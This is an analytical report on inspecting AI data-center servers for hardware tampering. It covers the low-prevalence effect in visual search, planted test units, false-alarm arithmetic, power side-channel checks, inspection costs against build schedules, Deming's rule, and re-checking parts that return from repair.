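The best-known experiment is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Participants searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans, and the researchers varied how many contained a target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report that these participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no target" start to give up too early.

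Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among other everyday objects. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4% and 10%. They had often noticed the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

Letting inspectors reopen a server they have just passed might therefore prevent some misses. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite research in which the effect persisted in harder searches despite this option, and searching a server board with thousands of parts is hard. Server inspectors would also work much more slowly than Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who averaged less than three seconds per picture.

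Radiologists work at a pace closer to a server inspector's. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the images over nine months so that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the readers in the later session knew they were taking part in a study.

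One tampered server among 10,000 would be far rarer than the cancers in that hospital. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

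*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from harmless objects. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The sensitivity s in the sampling formulas depends on how much evidence inspectors want before reporting an implant, as well as on the camera or scanner. A check that finds 90% of implants in a short trial with many altered boards may therefore find far fewer in a real delivery.

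The size of the drop is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias and few experiments with targets rarer than 1%. They also found a larger shift when participants learned after every picture whether they were right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that rarity increased misses among 106 people who received such feedback but had no reliable effect on misses among 98 who did not. Server inspectors rarely learn what they have missed, so they may do better than most laboratory participants, although the miss rate tripled in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, which also gave no feedback.

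### Attempts at a remedy

A second inspector helps less than one might expect. Chen and Howe cite a 2007 study by Wolfe's group in which two people who searched the same images tended to miss the same targets. A buyer who pairs inspectors to guard against bribery therefore can't assume that the pair's miss rate will be the square of a single inspector's.

The same group had more success with short bursts in which targets were common. Participants searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. Between these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images contained a target, and told participants whether their answers in those blocks were right. The miss rate for rare targets fell to about the same level as for common ones, but false alarms increased.

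Newly trained US airport screeners responded similarly. They searched five sets of images, of which only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they found a larger share of the objects in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain part of this gain. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an inspector would need a new burst at least every day.

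Incentives and working conditions also affect how well inspectors detect rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets improved their detection, although target frequency had a stronger effect. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested the European rule that screeners must stop viewing X-ray images after 20 minutes. Screeners in a laboratory maintained their performance for an hour. In a four-month airport trial, screeners found fewer targets over time only when they had to view many images per minute. This is a reason for server buyers not to rush inspectors to meet an installation date.

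### Planted test units

Airports plant false threats to train and test their screeners. Software inserts stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Some airports also send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Buser analyzed data from a European airport and concluded that the inserted pictures can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats.

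A server buyer could do the same by editing implants into some inspection photographs and soldering harmless extra components onto a few spare boards. The edited photographs are cheap but test only the person looking at them. The altered boards also test whether the inspector removes the right covers and photographs the right place.

The more units are planted, the more precisely the buyer can estimate the inspector's miss rate. If an inspector finds all 30 planted units, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because someone who misses 9.5% of implants would find all 30 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the inspector must find all of 59 planted units, and to show that it is below 1%, all of 299. If the inspector misses 10 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 5% to 18%. Buser likewise recommends about 100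 planted images per screener for a minimally reliable comparison between individuals.

These figures apply only to the kinds of implant that the buyer plants, and the buyer can't plant a kind that nobody on its side has thought of. If 100 planted units are divided equally among five kinds, an inspector who finds all 20 of one kind could still have a 14% miss rate for that kind. The planted units also have to look realistic. Buser cites research in which a third of the pictures inserted into airport screening looked unrealistic, so screeners may have learned to spot the editing instead of the weapon.

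Chen and Howe tested a more intensive use of planted targets, designed for breast screening, on students and other young adults who searched for simple shapes. One reader replaced the usual two, and 44% of images contained a planted target. The planted targets led readers to report more real targets but also to raise more false alarms, and the experiments did not clearly show that readers had become better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. The method may still be worthwhile for a server buyer, because a false alarm leads to one more examination, while missed tampering could lead to stolen model weights.

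Planting altered boards as a test requires careful records. Evans and colleagues told a radiologist that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, which kept the test secret without sending anyone for treatment. A buyer should keep a sealed list of altered boards, held by two people who do not inspect. Without that list, an altered board could end up in the cluster, or an insider could pass off a real implant as a test. Somebody also has to collect the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an audit of US screener training and testing, found that some airports failed to report their test results between 2009 and 2014.

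### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a buyer checks all 10,000 servers in a fleet, one of which has been tampered with. The check flags a tampered server 90% of the time (its sensitivity) and a clean one 1% of the time (its false-alarm rate). On average, it will flag about 100 clean servers and 0.9 tampered ones, so just under 1% of the flagged servers will have been tampered with.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, which the Cato Institute has used to argue that many tests for terrorists may do more harm than good. The table shows how the result changes with the number of tampered servers and the false-alarm rate when sensitivity is fixed at 90%.

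| Tampered servers in 10,000 | Servers flagged at 1% false alarms | Share of these that are tampered | Servers flagged at 5% false alarms | Share of these that are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% | 501 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 109 | 8% | 509 | 2% |
| 100 | 189 | 48% | 585 | 15% |

Even with a single tampered server, the check is very useful, because it narrows the search from 10,000 servers to about 100.

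The buyer can now X-ray just the flagged servers. If the X-ray has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one clean server will remain under suspicion, and a laboratory can take it apart. The chance of finding the tampered server is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the buyer had instead X-rayed 100 servers chosen at random, the chance would have been about 1%.

The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. But a harmless component change during production might cause both the quick check and the X-ray to flag thousands of servers. Later examinations can't find implants that the quick check missed, because they cover only the servers it flagged, so the buyer should also X-ray a small random sample of the servers that passed.

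### A quick check based on power use

In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose a quick check of this kind for microcontrollers, the small chips that control simple devices. A chip's power use changes slightly with every operation it performs. The inspector has the chip run a standard program, records its power use and compares the recording with those from clean chips. They plan to set the false-alarm rate at 1% to 5%, depending on how many flagged chips the laboratory can handle, and to send those chips for X-ray imaging or destructive analysis.

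Thummala and colleagues recorded an Atmel XMEGA microcontroller 2,000 times as it encrypted data with its normal firmware. They used 1,600 of these recordings to train a neural network to recognize normal behavior and the other 400 to set the alarm threshold. They then loaded firmware with four malicious changes and made another 2,000 recordings. The network flagged 93.2% of these at a 1% false-alarm rate and 97.1% at 5%. The table shows the results for each change on its own, with 1,000 recordings each.

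| Change to the firmware | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation that a particular input triggers | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in each encrypted output | 53% | 70% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% | 0% |

The hidden command went undetected because the test program never used it. Thummala and colleagues had included it to demonstrate this limit, which also applies to a hardware implant that stays inactive during the test. They describe the result as chance level, but the method flagged none of the recordings, whereas random guessing would have flagged 1% or 5% of them.

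The 93.2% is a share of recordings from a single chip in a single session, not a share of tampered devices as the paper describes it. The figure could understate the method's accuracy, because an inspector can record each chip many times. In 100 recordings, a clean chip would cause about one alarm and the chip with the wrong bit about 53, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But the figure could also overstate it, because two clean chips of the same model differ slightly in their power use, and the experiment did not test whether the network would mistake this for tampering. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from four alarms in 400 clean recordings, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.5%, or about 30 to 250 false alarms in a fleet of 10,000.

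All four changes were also in the firmware, which attestation can often check already. Thummala and colleagues did not test an added component or an altered circuit.

An AI server is a much harder target than this microcontroller. It can draw more than 10 kilowatts, and the total changes constantly with the fans and workload. An implant that uses 10 milliwatts would add about a millionth to that, so measuring power at the socket is very unlikely to reveal it. The method might work better on a management module (BMC) that an inspector has unplugged and placed on a test bench. Even then, the buyer would need authenticated clean modules for comparison and might have to retrain the network after each firmware update.

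### Can machines replace the inspector?

Software that compares photographs or X-ray scans with a clean reference applies the same threshold to the ten-thousandth server as to the first, but a person still has to decide what each alarm means. In the example above, that person reviews about 100 flagged servers, at most one of which has been tampered with, so targets are about as rare as in the hospital experiment. The radiologists in that experiment also had software that marked suspicious areas, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

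If the reviewer also dismissed 30% of the real alarms, a software check with 90% sensitivity followed by human review would find only 63% of implants. With the 12% miss rate from the later session, it would find 79%. Both are well above the 27% that players of the baggage game achieved with the rarest items. With automation, people can still miss implants when they review alarms, but the problem is smaller because the reviewer has 100 servers to consider instead of 10,000 and can spend much longer on each.

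The short queue also makes the remedies more practical. Adding 25 altered units to a queue of 100 alarms would make about one in five a real target. Reaching the same share in the full stream would take hundreds or thousands of planted units. The buyer can also require evidence before anyone dismisses an alarm. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar component would have to match it to the maker's parts list or a documented substitution, and send the server to the laboratory if it matches neither.

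## Inspection time and cost against cluster build schedules

Inspectors find more when they aren't rushed, but companies building AI clusters are in a hurry. To decide how much of a fleet to inspect, a buyer needs to know how many machines arrive each day and how long each check takes.

### How fast operators install machines

The usual reference point is Colossus, the cluster xAI built in Memphis in 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the build took four months (usually quoted as 122 days), and doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs took another 92 days. With eight GPUs to a server, the average was 102 servers a day in the first period and 136 in the second. The first average understates the peak, because preparing the building took up much of the 122 days. NVIDIA reported at the time that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

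Later sites have grown faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centers. It counts capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. It finds that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The weekly averages in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's dates and capacities.

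| Site | Period | H100 equivalents, start to end | Average growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | Sept 2024 to Feb 2025 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 4,200 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 to March 2026 | 300,000 to 690,000 | 10,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Oct 2025 to June 2026 | 370,000 to 740,000 | 11,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Sept 2025 to Nov 2026 | 130,000 to 1,020,000 | 16,000 |
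| Prometheus (Meta) | Oct 2025 to May 2026 | 92,000 to 760,000 | 21,000 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | Oct 2025 to Nov 2026 | 280,000 to 1,475,000 | 21,000 |

These figures are estimates. Capacity tends to come into use a whole building at a time, so the pace in a busy week may be several times the average. Epoch AI also puts the expansion of Colossus 1 from its first size to its second at 168 days, while xAI puts it at 92, perhaps because they count from different events.

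A GPU in a GB200 rack is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a rack of 72 is equivalent to roughly 180 H100s. If Abilene consists of such racks, its operator has installed about 86 racks a week, or 12 a day, for more than a year.

NVIDIA put total production at about 1,000 racks a week in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in August 2025. Three months earlier, in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said that major cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 72-GPU racks a week. Given the later production total, the earlier figure probably describes all those customers together.

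Capacity has grown since then. Foxconn, the largest contract electronics maker, could build 1,000 AI racks a week by November 2025, its chairman said in The Standard's *Foxconn Nvidia US14 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready*. Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* reports a plan to build 2,000 a week in the United States, or about 8,700 a month.

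Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day*, quotes an NVIDIA executive who expected about a dozen manufacturing partners to be able to make up to 1,000 of the newest racks a day. Mujtaba estimates that this would bring in at least $630 billion a quarter, which implies about $7 million per rack. Sales are still far below that. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion in revenue from these systems in their first big quarter. At $7 million each, that would pay for fewer than 3,000 racks, or about 220 a week.

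Making the hardware takes much longer than installing it. An analyst on NVIDIA's August 2025 call put the time from starting the silicon wafers to finishing a rack at 12 months. Three days of inspection would add less than 1% to that, although a delay at the end will affect the buyer more than one earlier on, because by then it has paid for the machines and has customers waiting.

### How long each check takes

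Thummala and colleagues write that X-ray tomography and destructive analysis take days to weeks per device, so laboratories use them only on small samples. This is a general judgment about chips, and published timings for whole AI servers are scarce. The table therefore gives rough planning estimates, not measurements, for an eight-GPU server. A station is one set of equipment with its staff, working one shift a day for 120 days. X-ray here means flat images of the main boards, and computed tomography (CT) means three-dimensional scans of them.

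| Check | Time per server (estimate) | Equipment per station (estimate) | Stations for 3% of 12,500 servers | Stations for all 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Minutes, mostly unattended | One management computer | 1 | 1 |
| Visual comparison | 2 hours for two people | $50,000 | 1 | 26 |
| X-ray | 1 day | $300,000 | 3 | 104 |
| CT | 3 days | $1 million | 9 | 313 |
| Teardown | 10 days | $2 million, plus the server | 31 | Impossible, as no servers would remain |

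Attestation is cheap enough for a buyer to repeat every day. Staff time goes into following up servers that fail for innocent reasons, such as a firmware version missing from the maker's published list. If 1% of the fleet failed this way and each case took half an hour, staff would need about 60 hours in total.

Scanning every server with CT would require about $313 million of equipment, or 8% of the fleet's $3.75 billion price. Each scanner would handle only 40 servers in the 120 days, so its price would come to $25,000 per server if the buyer had no further use for it. A laboratory that used the same scanner continuously for five years would spread that price over about 600 servers, at roughly $1,600 each. Shared laboratories therefore make more sense than buying scanners for each cluster.

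The hardware destroyed in a teardown costs more than the laboratory's time. If one server in ten has an implant, exposing the batch requires tearing down 44 servers, which would destroy about $13 million of equipment. The buyer can limit this cost by tearing down only the parts it most distrusts, such as the BMC modules.

A buyer can quickly replace some of these guesses by timing the first 50 visual inspections. This is worth doing before hiring all the inspectors, because the number needed is proportional to the time each server takes.

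### Inspecting 12,500 servers in 120 days

Suppose 12,500 eight-GPU servers, or 100,000 GPUs, arrive evenly over 120 days. Each server costs $300,000 and takes four staff-hours to inspect by visual comparison. Inspectors work eight-hour shifts and cost $100 an hour. These are round numbers, but the delivery rate is close to that of Colossus.

About 104 servers arrive each day. At four staff-hours each, inspecting them takes 417 staff-hours, which is work for 52 inspectors. If inspectors work five days a week, the buyer would have to employ about 73 to have 52 on shift every day. Inspecting all the servers takes 50,000 staff-hours and costs $5 million in wages. If each server took six hours, the buyer would need 78 inspectors on shift. At two staff-hours each, the 4,700 to 7,800 switches in such a cluster would require another 10 to 16 inspectors on shift.

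Waiting also costs money. A $300,000 server written off over five years loses about $164 of value a day, whether or not anyone uses it. Holding all 12,500 servers for one day each therefore costs about $2 million.

Inspecting 3% of the servers is far easier, because two inspectors can handle the 375 servers at about three a day. Their wages come to $150,000, and delaying each inspected server by a day costs about $62,000 in total.

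The buyer needs enough inspectors to keep up with deliveries. With 52 inspectors, each server waits a day or so and the cluster opens about a day late. With 26, a queue builds from the first day, the average wait is 60 days, and the last server leaves inspection on day 240. The inspectors still work 50,000 hours in total, so the buyer saves nothing on wages and loses $123 million in idle servers. A sudden large shipment causes similar delays on a smaller scale, so a buyer should have extra trained staff on call or a rule for switching to a smaller random sample when the queue grows.

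The $164 may be too high or too low. If the building has no power yet, the servers would sit idle anyway, so inspection delays nothing. If everything else is ready, the buyer loses whatever the servers would have earned, which could be much more than their fall in value. NVIDIA told investors in August 2025 that $3 million of GB200 equipment can generate $30 million in revenue. Spread evenly over five years, that revenue would be ten times the daily write-off. This is a seller's estimate, before electricity and other costs, but it explains why operators resist delays even when the write-off is small.

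### Rack-scale systems take longer

The same 100,000 GPUs fill 1,389 racks of 72. At Abilene's average rate, about 12 racks arrive each day. If it takes two staff-hours to slide out, photograph and check each of a rack's 27 trays, plus six to disconnect the rack, reconnect it and test for coolant leaks, each rack takes 60 staff-hours. If a rack costs $3 million, it loses $1,644 of its value a day.

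| | Servers, 3% | Servers, 100% | Racks, 3% | Racks, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units to inspect | 375 | 12,500 | 42 | 1,389 |
| Total staff-hours | 1,500 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 83,300 |
| Inspectors on shift | 2 | 52 | 3 | 87 |
| Wages | $150,000 | $5 million | $250,000 | $8.3 million |
| Holding each inspected unit for one day | $62,000 | $2.1 million | $69,000 | $2.3 million |

The estimate for racks assumes that inspectors leave the cold plates in place. Removing them means draining the coolant, replacing the heat-conducting paste and testing the seals. If this adds four staff-hours for each of the 18 compute trays, a rack takes 132 staff-hours, or about four days for a team of four, and full inspection requires 191 people.

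Newer racks should be quicker to handle. NVIDIA reports that workers can assemble a compute tray of its Vera Rubin system in one minute, while earlier trays took hours. If the simpler design halved the inspection time per tray, 48 inspectors could check all the racks instead of 87. But faster assembly doesn't shorten the time an inspector needs to photograph the boards and look for differences.

A buyer who samples 3% of the hardware must also choose between sampling whole racks and single trays. Sampling trays at random across the fleet would interrupt work on 56% of the racks, because a rack with 27 trays will usually contain at least one sampled tray. Sampling whole racks would interrupt only 42 racks, or 3%. Both methods have a 3% chance of catching a single tampered tray. But if an attacker has altered ten trays in the same rack, sampling trays has a 26% chance of catching at least one,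 while sampling racks still has a 3% chance. Sampling trays is therefore better protection against someone who had access to one rack for a night, and it is much easier to do before the trays are installed in racks.

### Damage and warranties

Opening a machine can break it. Static electricity can destroy a chip, a tray reinserted slightly crooked can bend connector pins, and a poorly closed coolant coupling can leak onto the boards below.

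Any damage rate for AI servers is currently a guess. If one opening in 100 led to a $50,000 repair, inspecting the whole fleet of 12,500 would damage 125 servers, and repairs would cost $6.3 million, more than the inspectors' wages. Each repair would also introduce an uninspected replacement part. The buyer can limit the damage by training inspectors on scrap units and by inspecting before the final acceptance test, which will then reveal many of their mistakes, though a weakened joint may still fail months later.

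Warranties commonly exclude damage from work that the maker has not authorized. The service manuals are a rough guide to what work makers consider normal. NVIDIA has little reason to object if a buyer inspects parts that its manuals explain how to replace, but the GB200 rack has far fewer such parts than the DGX B300. A buyer who removes the cold plates from the GPUs without written permission could therefore have trouble with any later warranty claim, even for an unrelated fault.

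Inspection terms are best settled before ordering, when the contract can state which covers the buyer may open, who pays for damage and whether one of the maker's technicians must be present. A technician could prevent mistakes, but would also learn which units the buyer selects and what the inspectors look for.

In the current market, a customer with a $3.75 billion order has less bargaining power than an order that size would normally give it, because the makers can sell everything they produce. Udinmwen (2026), in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*, reports that Foxconn's manufacturing is fully booked through 2028.

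### Inspecting at the integrator

A buyer can avoid much of the delay by sending inspectors to the integrator, where the trays are still open and nobody has to take a working rack apart. If an inspector finds something suspicious, the integrator can substitute another tray the same day. Inspection also overlaps with factory testing, so it may delay delivery by hours rather than days.

Final assembly is also much more concentrated than the rest of the supply chain. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries for its Vera Rubin systems, too many for any buyer to watch. About a dozen partners assemble the finished racks, and one customer's order may come from only two or three of them. Inspectors at the partners' plants can look for tampering from every earlier stage, although they won't see changes inside a chip.

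The arrangement should be part of the purchase from the start. An integrator with a full order book is unlikely to find floor space for 50 inspectors at short notice. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, argues more generally that security is simpler and cheaper to build into a data center at the outset than to add later.

Inspecting servers at the integrator doesn't catch tampering that happens on the way to the data center. Suppose inspectors examine every server at the integrator and a random 3% on arrival, with a check that detects 80% of implants. They have an 80% chance of catching an implant added before the integrator inspection, but only a 2.4% chance of catching one added in transit. An attacker who knows about the integrator inspection will therefore tamper with servers in transit.

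Seals and guards can narrow this gap. If seals on the crates reveal half of all secret openings, the chance of catching tampering in transit rises from 2.4% to 51%. The factory photographs should also help, because they show each board's own solder joints, scratches and label positions. An inspector at the data center can compare the board with its own earlier picture instead of a general reference, which makes it easier to notice if somebody has replaced or reworked it since it left the factory.

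The factory may soon become the only convenient place to inspect servers. According to DIGITIMES's *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃* (2026), Foxconn's plant in Texas will start mass-producing modular AI containers with Vera Rubin systems in early 2027. Opening the racks inside such a container after delivery would undo some of the factory work meant to save time. But a container has few doors, so a guard can watch it more easily than dozens of separate crates.

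### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming popularized a simple rule in the 1980s for deciding whether a factory should inspect incoming parts. Inspecting a part costs C. Leaving it uninspected costs p × L on average, where p is the expected share of bad parts and L is the loss from letting one through. Inspection therefore pays if

p > C/L

If p is the same for every part, the factory should inspect all of the parts or none, because inspecting only some costs more on average than the better of those two options.

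For a server buyer, C includes more than wages. The table shows how it could reach about $2,000 for a visual comparison under the earlier assumptions and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per server |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 4 hours at $100 | $400 |
| Idle server | 3 days at $164 | $490 |
| Damage | 1 in 100, at $50,000 each | $500 |
| Closer checks of flagged servers | 2 in 100, at $20,000 each | $400 |
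| Equipment, space and supervision | Rough allowance | $200 |

If a missed implant would cost the buyer $1 billion, the threshold is $2,000 divided by $1 billion, or two in a million per server. A fleet of 12,500 servers reaches that threshold only if there is a 2.5% chance that one of them carries an implant. Inspecting them all costs $25 million, which is 2.5% of $1 billion.

Under Deming's rule, a buyer who puts the chance of an attack at 1% expects to lose $10 million without inspection and should open no servers, while one who puts it at 5% expects to lose $50 million and should open them all. Nobody can estimate the chance well enough to say which buyer is right. The next table gives the break-even chance that one server in the fleet is tampered with, for other losses and inspection costs. The lowest inspection cost covers only wages, and the highest is a guess at what CT might cost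 per server.

| Loss from a missed implant | $400 per server | $2,000 per server | $20,000 per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 25% | Never worthwhile |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The size of the loss also depends on whose losses are counted. IAPS values the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, and argues that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to competitors and national security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the country $10 billion. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the company saves money by not inspecting, while the government would want it to open every server.

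### Where the rule misleads

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every implant. If it finds only a fraction s of them, the threshold rises to C/(s × L). At 80% sensitivity, the break-even chance of an attack in the main example rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. If inspectors found only 27% of implants, as players of the baggage game did with the rarest items, the break-even chance would be 9.3%.

The rule also treats each server as a separate risk, which is wrong for mass compromise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has altered 100 of the 12,500 servers, and that missing them all would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million. Opening 600 random servers costs $1.2 million and, with a perfect check, has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100 if they exist. The buyer would then inspect the rest and find the others. Sampling therefore cuts the expected loss to about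 $0.4 million, and the possibility of a full inspection adds about $1.2 million in expected cost. Opening the remaining 11,900 servers after a clean sample would cost another $23.8 million to remove the remaining $0.4 million of expected loss. In this example, sampling is much cheaper than inspecting every server or none.

Deming's rule also ignores deterrence. Deming was concerned with faulty parts, which don't become more common when nobody looks for them, but a spy may attack because the buyer doesn't inspect. The attacker in the earlier example would lose nine times the possible gain if caught, and stays away once the buyer commits to opening 11% of its servers. At $2,000 per server, these inspections cost $2.75 million. If there would otherwise be a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, the commitment avoids an expected loss of $10 million, yet a buyer who followed Deming's rule would open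 no servers.

The chance of tampering differs between machines, so a buyer should apply the rule to each group separately. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% and half of that chance falls on 50 servers that store the model weights. The expected tampered share of those 50 is 100 in a million, far above the threshold of two in a million, so the buyer should open all of them for $100,000. For the other 12,450 servers, the share is 0.4 in a million, so under the rule the buyer would leave them closed.

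## Field data: hardware failures and re-checking what returns from repair

Even a cluster that passed a full inspection on arrival gradually accumulates uninspected replacement parts. If 10% of servers need a part replaced each year, up to 41% of the cluster's servers will contain at least one replacement part after five years. Because these parts arrive one at a time, they are far easier for a buyer to check than a delivery of thousands of servers, but also easier for an attacker to tamper with.

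### How often parts fail

Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of these interruptions. GPU memory accounted for 23% of all interruptions, faulty GPU computation for 7%, and switches and cables for 5%. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have 29 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day, so the number of failures may grow faster than the number of GPUs.

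Many interruptions end with a restart, without any part being replaced. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which had 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days. The usual remedy for the errors it lists is to reset the GPU or reboot the server. The paper describes one GPU replacement in detail, after the server had stopped recognizing the GPU. One replacement in 55 days among 63 servers is about 10% of servers a year, but with only one event, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

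Operators also differ in what they send back. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer and found that the GSP, a small control processor inside the GPU, was the most failure-prone part of the GPU hardware. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), most GPUs with a failed GSP have to go back to the maker, but Lablup lists a GPU reset as the remedy for a GSP error.

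Some fleets have had much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. *GATE* (2025) reports about 0.3 failures per GPU per year in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Many of those were early failures, and the replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer.

Network parts fail less often, but there are many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors. A cluster with 100,000 such links would have about two link failures a day. If all of its 4,700 to 7,800 switches failed at Alibaba's rate, 29 to 48 would fail each year. Optical modules caused 6.7% of Alibaba's training failures and network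 cards caused 9.1%, according to *SHIFT* (2025).

Meta's *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports 0.2 to 0.9 network card failures per 1,000 servers per month, excluding two known software and compatibility faults. Those servers handle web pages, caching and advertising, so the rate may not apply to AI clusters, where each server has ten cards under a heavier load.

Failures also tend to recur in the same machines. Three of the ten GPU failures that Lablup analyzed were in one server. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so its team excludes them from large training runs. A few servers may therefore receive several new parts each while most keep their original ones, in which case the 41% above is too high. An inspector should treat a server's third repair in a year as a reason to inspect the whole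 machine.

### From failure rates to parts per day

No published study gives a yearly rate of part exchanges for current AI servers, so the 10% is an assumption. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have 1,250 exchanges a year, or 3.4 a day. The table compares this with other rates, assuming that each check takes four staff-hours, the same as a visual comparison of a new server.

| Basis | Exchanges a year | Exchanges a day | Inspectors on shift |
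|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% of GPUs replaced a year, as in the 1,056-GPU study | 450 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10% of servers a year (assumption) | 1,250 | 3.4 | 2 |
| IBM's failure rates, if they refer to servers and every failure needs a part | 3,000 to 7,500 | 8 to 21 | 4 to 10 |
| Meta's hardware interruptions, if every one needs a part | 8,200 | 22 | 11 |
| Titan's GPU failures | 30,000 | 82 | 41 |

In every row except the last, a small team can check every part that comes in, whereas inspecting the whole original delivery took 52 inspectors. At 10% a year, the wages come to $500,000. Exchanges won't arrive evenly, so the buyer needs a shelf for parts waiting to be checked. If failures are independent, an average of 3.4 exchanges a day means eight or more will arrive on about nine days a year.

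Checking every part instead of a 3% sample makes tampering much more likely to be caught. If the check catches 80% of tampered parts and the buyer runs it before using the part, an attack is no longer worthwhile even when the attacker would lose only a quarter as much if caught as it hopes to gain.

Time is less of an obstacle to inspecting hardware during repair than during construction. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that network card repairs took an average of 125 hours for Meta's own card and 198 hours for another vendor's, so an extra day for a security check would add 12% to 19% to the repair time. In *SIGMA* (2025), a report on training with newly introduced hardware, repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced the AI chips. The cluster's operators also had to validate each server before returning it to work, which took 29 hours on average at first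 and about four hours by the sixth month. A security check could run alongside such tests.

Spare servers allow even more time to re-check repaired ones. Cui estimates that a large cluster needs 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures, which would be 625 to 2,500 servers here. An operator with that many spares can replace a failed server at once and keep it in quarantine for a week after repair.

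### Most removed chips are never explained

A failed part might be evidence of tampering, but operators mostly discard it. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Google swaps about 0.5% of all chips in its data centers over their lifetime because of defects that the manufacturers' tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. Google never fully diagnoses most of the chips it swaps, because replacing them is cheaper.

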